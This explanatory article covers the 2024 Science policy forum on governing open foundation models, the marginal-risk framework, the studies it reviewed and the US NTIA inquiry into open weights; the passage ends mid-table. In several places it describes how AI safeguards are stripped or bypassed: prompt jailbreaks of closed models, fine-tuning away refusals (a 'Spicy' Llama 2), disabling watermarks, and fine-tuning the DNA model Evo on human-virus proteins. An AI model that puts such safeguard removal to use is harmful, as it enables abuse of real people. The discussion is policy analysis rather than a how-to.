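# "Considerations for governing open foundation models": the 2024 Science policy forum and the debate over marginal risk

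## What does the article argue, and where did it come from?

*Science* published *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, a policy article by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and eight co-authors, on 11 October 2024 (volume 386, pages 151–153). The article concerns the regulation of AI models that anyone can download and run. It argues mainly that a rule can treat all developers alike on paper and still burden those who release their models openly the most. In related work, the same authors argue that restrictions on open release should rest on marginal risk, the risk that open release adds beyond a stated baseline, such as closed models or search engines.

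### Weights and the range of release

Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A foundation model is open if its weights are widely available, even if its developer doesn't publish the training data or code. Every other foundation model counts as closed, including those the public uses through a website, because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

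"Open" in this sense is looser than "open source". The standard definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on who may use a program and for what, but Meta's licence for Llama 2 restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users. This comparison comes from *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), an issue brief that the same ten authors published that December under the same title as the later article. The brief also has a scale of release options, adapted from work by the researcher Irene Solaiman. An API, in the table below, is a programming interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour and can remove its safeguards.

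| Release option | What outsiders can do | Example in 2023 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) | Closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model on a website | Pi (Inflection) | Closed |
| API access | Build software that sends it requests | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Closed |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, on the developer's terms | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Closed |
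| Weights | Download, run and alter it | Llama 2 (Meta) | Open |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how it was made, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Open |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Open |

A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. A company that offers a model through an API can suspend a customer, tighten a filter or switch the service off. But anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, share them and run them on a computer with no connection to the company. Deleting the original download page does not remove those copies. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but people with bad intentions can ignore it. The opposing camps agree on this point, and the lawyer Joe Khawam starts from the same loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and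 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), an article about restricting exports.

Developers have real but partial control over closed models. Bommasani and colleagues concede in the brief that dividing models into open and closed may oversimplify, since determined users could also use prompts to bypass a closed model's safeguards. But a closed model's developer who learns of a successful attack can change the model that everyone is using, while an open model's developer can only improve the next one.

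### From a workshop to *Science*

The project began with a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models jointly organised in September 2023. Kevin Klyman, one of the ten authors, described it in *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). At the time of the workshop, negotiators in Brussels were arguing over exemptions for open models in the EU's AI Act, and members of the US Congress had asked Meta to explain why it had released the weights of its LLaMA model.

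Both of the article's themes came up in the discussion. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and another of the article's ten co-authors, said the community should ask whether regulation was necessary "given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual". Mitchell Baker, then head of Mozilla, called liability for harm a thorny issue that nobody had resolved even for ordinary closed-source software.

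The brief followed in December. In a blog post from the same week, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, members of the group wrote that the brief drew on the workshop and that they were working on a longer paper with a broad group of experts. That paper, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", came out in February 2024 with 25 authors and set out the debate's framework for assessing marginal risk. The *Science* article appeared eight months later, after a US government inquiry into open weights had ended.

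Six of the ten authors worked at Stanford when the brief came out: Bommasani, Klyman, Ho, Daniel Zhang, Marietje Schaake and Percy Liang, who directed the Center for Research on Foundation Models. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were at Princeton, where Narayanan directed the policy centre that co-hosted the workshop. Shayne Longpre was a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, and Ashwin Ramaswami was a law student at Georgetown University.

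The article's published abstract is short and general. Bommasani and colleagues write that open models can help society, that people worry about distinct risks from them, and that most proposals may affect open and closed models unevenly without naming open ones. The abstract does not mention any particular rule or use the term "marginal risk". AcaWiki's *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, an unsigned public summary, gives more detail. It attributes to the article the marginal-risk test, a criticism of licensing by computing power, and objections to developer liability, watermarking mandates and data-disclosure duties. The 2023 brief contains the reasoning behind those objections and illustrates it with bills and lawsuits. That reasoning therefore reflects the law and technology of late 2023, and the authors may have shifted their emphasis in the ten months before *Science*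 published the article.

The abstract and the brief agree on the benefits of open models. Both say that open models spread power, because the people who build on a model can decide which uses to allow. Both also say that open models help innovation, because some research needs direct access to a model's internals and small firms can choose among models that often cost less than closed ones. The brief puts more weight on transparency than the abstract does. In it, Bommasani and colleagues report that open developers scored on average 20 percentage points higher than closed ones in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covered only ten developers, so one or two companies could change that gap considerably. It also measured how much developers disclosed, and doesn't show whether the disclosure helped anyone.

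### The uneven burden

Many proposed rules make developers responsible for what happens after they release a model. How hard this duty is to meet depends on how much the developer can see and stop. A closed developer receives every request on its own servers, so it can keep records, refuse some requests and cut off the people who make them. An open developer does not learn about most uses of its model. Even if a rule is worded identically for both, only the closed developer has the means to comply.

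Bommasani and colleagues add in the brief that open developers tend to have less money, because the largest AI companies are disproportionately closed. This argument is weaker, since Meta was a leading open developer even then. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that Nvidia and Microsoft were among more than 250 organisations that signed a public letter in favour of open weights in the summer of 2026. A rich company can pay for more lawyers, but it is no more able than a poor one to recall a file, so the argument about control still holds even if open developers have plenty of money.

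The difference is easiest to see in liability for downstream harm. The brief gives the example of a US proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which suggested that developers might be held liable. The authors were especially worried about laws that would cover content from a model's "derivatives", the altered versions that other people make.

Suppose a company releases an image model with a filter against sexual pictures. A stranger downloads it, removes the filter, fine-tunes the model on photographs of a real woman and uses it to make illegal images of her. He then uploads the altered model to a sharing site, where others do the same. The victim wants to hold someone responsible. The stranger is plainly guilty, but he may be anonymous or have no money. The site could have taken the altered model down. The company that trained the original is easy to identify and has money,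 and a law that covers derivative models would let the victim sue it. But the company could not have prevented the harm after releasing the model, and it may not have known about the altered version until she sued.

If the same stranger uses a closed image model, he has to open an account, the filter runs on a server he cannot touch, and the company can log his requests and shut him out. He may still get something past the filter, but the company faces fewer such cases and can point to its precautions when one occurs. It can also roughly estimate what the risk will cost and include that in what it charges customers. According to the brief, some closed developers were confident enough in 2023 to promise their customers protection against copyright claims. An open developer does not know how many copies exist or how long people will keep using them, and it usually earns nothing from a copy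 on a stranger's computer.

The authors described the damage such a law would do in two ways within a week. The brief said that liability "could chill" the open ecosystem, while *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* said that liability and provenance rules would amount to a "de facto ban". The brief's wording is safer, because neither text estimates the damage or names a developer who held back a model for fear of being sued. Much would also depend on the legal standard, which the brief doesn't discuss. If a victim must prove negligence, an open developer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care before release, for example by choosing its training pictures sensibly and testing how easily others could misuse the model. Under strict liability, where the victim need not prove fault, that care would be no defence. "De facto ban" therefore describes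 strict liability for every derivative much better than it describes a duty of care.

Duties to mark or trace a model's output are harder for open developers to meet than for closed ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern in text or a picture that software can later detect. Several governments promoted watermarking or similar techniques in 2023, and the brief cites the US executive order on AI, China's rules on generative AI, and voluntary codes from Canada and the G7. A closed developer can add the mark on its own servers before the user sees anything. An open developer can release its model with marking switched on, but anyone who has the weights can run them with software that skips that step. Fine-tuning can also destroy the mark. Bommasani and colleagues report that the watermarks then available for language models did not survive modification, and they conclude that open developers may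 be unable to meet a duty to guarantee provenance downstream.

The word "guarantee" matters there, because developers could comply with a law that only required them to include a watermark by default, although it would catch only users who left the watermark in place. The authors suggest tracking the origin of trustworthy material instead. For example, a news agency could attach a verifiable signature to its photographs. This approach needs cooperation only from people who want to be believed, so it works equally well whether a forger used an open model or a closed one.

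The third kind of burden is legal exposure for publishing training data, which doesn't come from a new rule. Copyright owners sued Stability AI over its use of the LAION image datasets, which allegedly contained their work. Artists can search a public dataset for their own pictures, but if a developer keeps its data secret, they may have no way to show that the model was trained on their work. A company that discloses its data could therefore run a greater risk of a lawsuit than one that trained on the same pictures in secret. The brief calls this a perverse incentive.

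This burden falls mostly on developers who publish their training data, as groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI tend to do. A company that publishes only weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, mostly escapes it. A copyright owner might reply that the exposure is deserved and that the real scandal is how secretive companies avoid it. The authors come close to agreeing. They write in the brief that compulsory disclosure of training data may be beneficial in some cases, and a rule that applied to everyone would remove the advantage of secrecy. According to AcaWiki's summary, however, the *Science* article lists data-disclosure duties among the rules that can weigh too heavily on open developers. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to badly designed duties, and the summary does mention designing disclosure so that it does not discourage the release of data. Still,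 the brief is more favorable to compulsory disclosure than the summary is.

Licensing by training compute would require a developer to get government permission for any model trained with more than a set amount of calculation. Regulators measure this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, open models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations lose their exemption from some duties, though they don't need a licence. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues list licensing among the proposals likely to hurt open developers disproportionately, but they don't work through the reasons as they do for liability. One plausible reason is that an official who licenses a closed model can attach conditions and revoke the licence if things go wrong, whereas published weights can't be recalled, so a cautious official will demand far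 more evidence before allowing their release.

The article does argue in detail that licensing would miss the models behind the best-documented harm from open models in 2023, which was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. Those image models took far less computing power to train than the big language models. The company in the example above would probably never have needed a licence. But a high threshold would also spare most small developers, including open ones, so the burden would fall only on the few organisations able to train very large models and willing to give them away.

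### Does giving up control justify the burden?

Developers choose whether to publish weights, and a company that does so knows in advance that it is giving up its power to stop abuse. If the law then excuses the company because it has no control, the law rewards it for giving up control, while a closed competitor still pays for filters and staff. On this view, a rule about a dangerous activity should weigh more on the people who engage in it, so the unevenness is not a defect. William Isaac of Google DeepMind made a milder version of this point at the 2023 workshop, where he said that releasing highly capable systems to the public "is not costless".

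The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has turned this view into a model bill. It would make developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If several such developers contributed to a model, the victim could recover the whole sum from any of them, and they would then divide it according to how much of the harm each had caused. According to one of the bill's headings, open-weight releases "carry responsibility". The bill would not help the woman in the example, since her injury does not count as a catastrophe under it, but it is based on the idea that developers remain responsible for a model after it is downloaded.

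The authors argue that the model is often the wrong place to intervene. In the image case, the altered model spreads through sites where people share such models. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* describes how one site, CivitAI, let users post bounties for pornography of real people and rewarded whoever built the best model for the job. Regulators who act against that site can target the people who make the abuse easy without restricting harmless uses of the original model. The blog post says such choke points are likely to be more effective targets, but the brief leaves open whether action against platforms would work better for sexual imagery.

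The caution is warranted. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and shows nobody the results passes through no choke point, and a site that closes may reopen in another country. The answer also concerns prevention, but the objection was about responsibility. Even if policing the sites is the best way to reduce the number of victims, somebody has to compensate the remaining victims, and it is fair to ask whether the company that made the chain possible should pay a share.

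So the unevenness of a rule does not show that the rule is wrong. The brief claims that these rules burden open developers "without meaningfully reducing risk", and its argument depends mostly on the quoted part. If open release adds little harm to what closed models and older tools already allow, a heavy burden on it will prevent little harm. If open release adds a great deal of harm, the burden may be justified, however unequally it falls.

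Lawmakers also have options between a de facto ban and no duty at all. At the workshop, Peter Cihon of GitHub proposed that every open developer should assess risks and document its model, with further duties only above a threshold. The brief mainly recommends caution and consulting open developers before lawmakers act. This is a modest request, and there is some evidence that such consultation works. Slater writes that many AI proposals still assume a single company controls everything downstream, but that open-source developers in California recently pointed out such mismatches to legislators and won changes that preserved the bills' safety aims.

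The liability question is open again in Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Two weeks earlier, the announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties but no such liability. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the provision covers models that go wrong by themselves, so it would not obviously apply when a stranger deliberately fine-tunes a released model to make illegal pictures.

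## What is marginal risk, and how did the authors assess it?

Marginal risk is the risk society faces when a model's weights are open, minus the risk it would face in a stated baseline. The 25-author paper that followed the brief, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), mainly uses two baselines: closed models and older technology such as web search. It counts only harm from deliberate misuse. AcaWiki's summary attributes the same two baselines to the *Science* article.

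### How the baseline changes the answer

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of attempts at an attack succeed when the attacker has only web search, 2.5% with a closed model and 3% with an open one. Compared with web search, open release adds 2 percentage points, or 20 extra successes in every 1,000 attempts. Compared with the closed model, it adds half a point, or 5 extra successes. Both figures are correct, so people who don't name their baselines can disagree about the added risk even when they accept the same data.

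The relevant figure depends on the decision. A government considering a ban on open release while closed models stay on sale should use the half-point figure, because attackers who lose the open model can switch to a closed one. The 2-point figure measures the increase since people had only web search, and three quarters of that increase would remain after the ban.

A success rate also doesn't show how many people try. Suppose that free and anonymous access doubles the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, and that 60 of them succeed with the open model, where 25 would have succeeded with the closed one. Open release has then added 35 successes, although the success rate is only half a percentage point higher. The harm from each success matters too, since a half-point increase is far more serious for a pandemic than for a petty scam.

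Older open models can also serve as a baseline. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model with the same 3% success rate, releasing another like it adds almost no risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the US government's 2024 inquiry into open weights, included this comparison in its own definition of marginal risk.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to protect it. The example here is spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to its recipient.

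1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse vector, the specific way of doing harm, and states who would do it, by what method and with what resources. A lone swindler and an intelligence service would not use a model in the same way.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. How often do such emails already work, and how much damage do they do?
3. Describe the existing defences without open models. Some are technical, such as spam filters, and others are legal, such as penalties for fraud.
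4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If filters stop malicious emails regardless of who or what wrote them, a model that writes more of them adds little.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Email companies might improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The conclusion may depend, for example, on a forecast of how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

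Kapoor and colleagues give examples of several possible outcomes of the fourth step. A language model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus only duplicates an existing risk. A model fine-tuned to make sexual images of a particular person creates a new one. Computer-generated images of child abuse might overwhelm the police even where such images are already illegal. If the baseline is a closed model, the analyst also has to check how well its safeguards work.

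The fifth step makes the result partly a forecast, because a risk that looks large on the day of release may shrink once defenders react, and nobody can measure their reaction in advance. Kapoor and colleagues also rate risks with words such as "low" and "considerable" instead of numbers, and they set no threshold above which a government should act. Two analysts could therefore follow all six steps and still disagree, though they could at least see which step they disagreed about.

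### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then used the steps to review one earlier study for each of seven misuse vectors: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, nonconsensual sexual images of adults, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies were incomplete under the framework. This means that none of the six, taken alone, is enough to show that open models add to the risk, though the authors stress that it doesn't make the studies flawed.

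The complete one was Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report on computer-made images of child sexual abuse, written with Thorn, a nonprofit that works against such abuse. The report found that photorealistic computer-made images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums examined. It described existing defences, including laws and the digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. It also gave evidence that open models in particular were responsible, since most of the computer-made material came from the Stable Diffusion family of image models, whose weights anyone can download, and users had disabled its watermark.

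They also explained how the harm could grow even while the images were rare. People could train a model on pictures of a real victim and so abuse her again, and a man caught with photographs of real abuse could claim that a computer had made them. They examined possible remedies, such as removing known abuse images from training data, and discussed where each fell short. They acknowledged that the legal status of such images was uncertain. A study is complete in this sense if it covers every step, whether it finds the added risk to be large or small.

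The study of biological weapons was far less complete. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) organised an event where participants tried to learn how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Participants entered openly malicious requests into two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and a "Spicy" one tuned to drop its safeguards. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire biological weapons, however well developers safeguarded the models.

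Kapoor and colleagues gave the study full credit for naming the threat and partial credit for its account of existing defences, which left out controls on buying raw materials. They gave it no credit for the other four steps. The main gap was that the study compared two versions of the same model, which can show the effect of the safeguards but not how far the participants would have got with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues also offered no evidence that closed models' safeguards would have held.

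That criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the study's conclusion, which was about future models. A group with only web search would have shown how much Llama 2 added in 2023, but not how much a better model might add later.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that did have such a group. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. OpenAI gave everyone internet access and half of each group GPT-4 as well, then set them research tasks covering the stages of making a biological weapon. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning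 that chance could plausibly explain it.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set this result, and a similar one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, "in stark contrast" to the claims of Gopal and colleagues. They read too much into the trials. OpenAI warned that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI's result would have been statistically significant without a correction that some critics thought inappropriate. The RAND trial was also small, with 15 teams of three people.

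GPT-4 is also a closed model, so OpenAI measured what a language model adds to internet access, not what open release adds to closed release. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which is closer to an open model with its safeguards removed. But no comparable group of experts used the ordinary GPT-4, and a government would need that comparison if it wanted to restrict only open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

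The count of six out of seven does not measure the whole field, because Kapoor and colleagues picked a single study for each vector and did not require it to have compared open models with anything. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of today's open models existed. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. However, the paper's appendix gives a reason for every score and cites the relevant pages or sections, so readers can check the scores.

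### Why software flaws and sexual images got different verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for two kinds of misuse: automatically finding flaws in software, and digitally altering pictures to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They called both analyses preliminary.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
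| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, early repairs, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use of an open model | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
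| Ease of new defence | Defenders can use the same models | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Verdict in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Both harms are older than foundation models, and people already had tools for both. The assessments differ at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open models. For sexual images, there had been incidents with real victims. The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because hackers have good reason to hide their methods, while images tend to come to light once people share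 them.

Closed models also offer more protection against fake nude images of real people than against the misuse of software flaws. People who ask a model to find weak points in a program often want to fix them, so even a company that reads every request can't easily tell who means harm. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, and both found the flaw. One example can't establish that the two were equally good, but it shows that the closed service answered the question. A request for a nude picture of a named actress is much easier to recognise as harmful. The developer of a closed model can refuse it, but users of an open model can get around the refusal, so open release removes a safeguard that does some good in this case.

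The two risks differ even more at the fifth step, which covers how easily people can defend against them. A software company can run the model on its own code to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Google had already used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that tests programs by feeding them unexpected input. A woman whose photographs are online can't protect herself by running an image model, so she depends on websites to take down fake images of her and on laws that may not reach anonymous or encrypted channels.

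To address the considerable risk from sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues favoured action against the distribution of the images and of models specially tuned to make them, rather than keeping image models closed. People already had the models they were misusing on their own computers, and a ban on new releases would not remove them. A large marginal risk can therefore be a poor argument for restricting weights if the restriction comes too late to prevent the harm.

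The finding that marginal risk is low for software flaws is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders won't change dramatically as models improve. People worried about cyberattacks dispute this assumption. The finding also covers only the discovery of flaws, and the authors say that writing malicious software needs a separate analysis. In their blog post, Kapoor and colleagues warn that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove that the risk will stay low.

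### The authors' view of other misuse in 2023

The 2023 brief contains shorter judgements on the other vectors, several of which rest on the same idea. If a model makes one stage of a crime easier but the main difficulty lies in another stage, the crime may not become much more common.

Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to biological weapons. They wrote in December 2023 that the dangerous information in language models was also available from Wikipedia and the US National Academies, and that an attacker would still need equipment and laboratory experience to make and release a pathogen. They suggested that governments might do better to intervene later in the process, for example by screening the customers of companies that sell genetic sequences. Their argument is strong for a model that only recites facts, but weaker for one that helps a novice work out why an experiment has failed,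 because the argument relies on laboratory work being difficult. OpenAI's trial did not test this kind of help, since its participants did no laboratory work.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that disinformation is harder to spread than to write, so the platforms that control what people see were a better target for policy than the models. They knew of no evidence at the time that open models had made society more susceptible to disinformation. They argued similarly that the damage in spear-phishing comes from the malware attached to an email, which browsers and operating systems already guard against.

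The authors were less sure about voice cloning, in which a scammer imitates a relative's voice and asks for money. They wrote that nobody had shown these scams to work better than ordinary ones, but that closed developers could at least deter some scammers by requiring a credit card and tracing recordings back to the customer. They concluded that the evidence was thin for most vectors, and said explicitly that this doesn't mean the risk is absent.

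### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues write that their framework is not a complete guide to deciding whether to release a model. It has no procedure for weighing the added risk against the benefits of open release, or for counting what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. In the invented example, an analyst could establish that open release causes five more successful attacks and still not know whether to allow it, because that would depend on how bad the attacks were and what else people would do with the model.

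The framework also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, because the analyst has to begin by naming a threat. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw published weights when an unforeseen use turns up. The authors also admit that identifying a good defence doesn't ensure that the people needed to carry it out will cooperate. To reduce sexual abuse, for example, developers of image models would need to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI.

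The definition covers only intentional misuse, so it excludes accidents. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) include accidents in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, such as when a well-meaning company weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

Kapoor and colleagues also set aside the possibility that AI systems might escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. In a footnote, they say without giving a reason that they do not consider these "speculative AI takeover scenarios". Readers who regard a takeover as the main danger of advanced AI will therefore find no estimate of whether open release makes it more likely. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, but they explain that they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

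## How did the US government's inquiry into open weights use the idea?

On 30 October 2023, shortly before the brief came out, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In it he directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about foundation models with widely available weights, then report to him on their risks and benefits and recommend policies. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, did the work.

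The order covered only "dual-use" foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters (individual weights) and could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The minimum size excluded many of the image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures.

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, more than ten weeks before the *Science* article appeared, so the article can't have influenced the report. Any influence came through the December 2023 brief, the framework paper of late February 2024 and a written comment that the authors sent NTIA on 27 March.

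NTIA opened the consultation with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, dated 20 February 2024. In it, the agency cited the brief on transparency and on the range between open and closed models. It also asked how the security risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. These are the authors' two baselines, although the comparison is natural enough that NTIA may have arrived at it independently.

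### What the authors and other commenters told NTIA

Nine of the ten authors, all except Ramaswami, joined 12 other people in signing Stanford HAI's March comment, *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The signatories urged NTIA to put marginal risk at the centre of its report. They wanted federal agencies to assess it, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They also argued that there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and that the government should have substantial evidence before placing substantial requirements on developers.

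As in their earlier work, they made an exception for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. They were open to some duties on developers, and suggested that the government consider disclosure requirements to produce better evidence.

The framework paper had called six of its seven studies incomplete but not necessarily flawed. In the comment, the authors were more forceful, telling NTIA that the six studies "do not provide persuasive evidence" of marginal risk. This was a finding about seven chosen studies, but an official could easily have read it as a finding about the risk itself.

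NTIA received 332 comments and wrote in its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that commenters generally agreed it should analyse marginal risks and benefits. Endnote 30 quotes 17 comments as examples, including those from Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It doesn't give the number of commenters who agreed. Companies that publish open models had an obvious interest in a test that requires evidence before restrictions, but civil society groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted it too.

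The note also seems to count the authors' comment twice. It quotes one passage under Bommasani's name and credits another to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a separate group of experts. The second passage doesn't appear in the group's own comment, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024). The mistake is understandable, because Bommasani, Schaake and a third person signed both comments. The working group used the authors' definition of marginal risk but also asked for "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests before release, in proportion to the risk.

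Commenters who accepted the test drew different conclusions from it. Databricks, a software company, told NTIA that even for the most capable open models, the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted the government to start preparing, but not yet impose, narrow export controls that could stop developers from publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities.

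In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that small trials had found no statistically significant help for would-be attackers. But it considered current abilities a poor guide to future ones, because no trial had tested a model trained specifically on virology and automated laboratories were reducing the need for practical skill.

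The centre's best example was Evo, an open model that designs DNA and proteins. For safety, its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, from the training data. Less than a month after the release, somebody had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Such shells have uses in medicine, and the result was not a weapon. But it showed that a developer who leaves dangerous knowledge out of an open model can't guarantee that it stays out. An assessment made on the day of release would therefore miss some of the risk.

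### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA defined a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from technologies other than AI, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. The risk comes from models that developers will release openly in the future, over and above the open models already available.

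The first two conditions roughly match the paper's baselines, though NTIA added smaller AI models to the second. The third condition makes older open models a baseline too, because a ban can stop only new releases.

In the invented example from the previous section, open release adds 5 successes per 1,000 attempts compared with a closed model. If 29 of every 1,000 attempts already succeed with an older open model, and 30 succeed with the new one, stopping the new model would prevent only 1 success per 1,000 attempts, because attackers could go back to the older one.

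This way of counting can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, together they add 10 successes per 1,000 attempts, yet none of them looks worth stopping by itself. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models. But the three conditions include no rule for adding up small increases.

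The conditions also fit badly with nonconsensual sexual images, the harm for which the authors had the best evidence. NTIA cited the framework paper on why open models increase this risk, but noted that people make such images with models well below 10 billion parameters, many of which were already public. The harm therefore does not easily meet the second and third conditions, although it was happening to real people. NTIA partly avoided this result by explaining that the third condition matters most for policies that restrict weights. The government could still respond to harm from existing models in other ways, such as better content moderation.

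NTIA's findings on other dangers were close to those of Kapoor and colleagues. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with making weapons of mass destruction than information on the internet did, but that future models might. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and cited the framework paper's point that hackers may not bother to replace their existing tools. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA left out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which it called speculative and too early to discuss in depth.

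NTIA acknowledged the main difficulty with its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and they learn little from them about the next model. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting an open model might therefore arrive only after its release, when it is too late to restrict it.

### Watching for danger instead of restricting weights

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It wrote that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would make it harder to learn more about the technology.

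This conclusion favours release in practice, though it sounds neutral, because developers may publish weights while the evidence is uncertain and the government has to make the case for stopping them. "Considerations for governing open foundation models" had called for much the same thing. Such a default makes sense if warning signs appear early enough to act on, so NTIA's policy depended heavily on the quality of the monitoring.

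Under the plan, the government would first collect evidence by supporting research and encouraging audits, or requiring them where it had the authority. It would then compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance. If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, it could restrict weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by limiting access to dangerous materials.

NTIA looked to closed models for early warning. If a closed model could do something dangerous, an open one would probably be able to do it later, and NTIA called the gap the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, while Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. Even 18 months is not long for a government to notice a danger, agree on a response and defend it in court. NTIA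 also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

An appendix to the report shows how the thresholds might work in the case of a person in the United States who uses AI to build a weapon. Experts would track how much training such a person still needs and how easy the materials are to get. Each combination of the two leads to a set of possible responses. In the table below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain classes, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on how customers fine-tune closed models.

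| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
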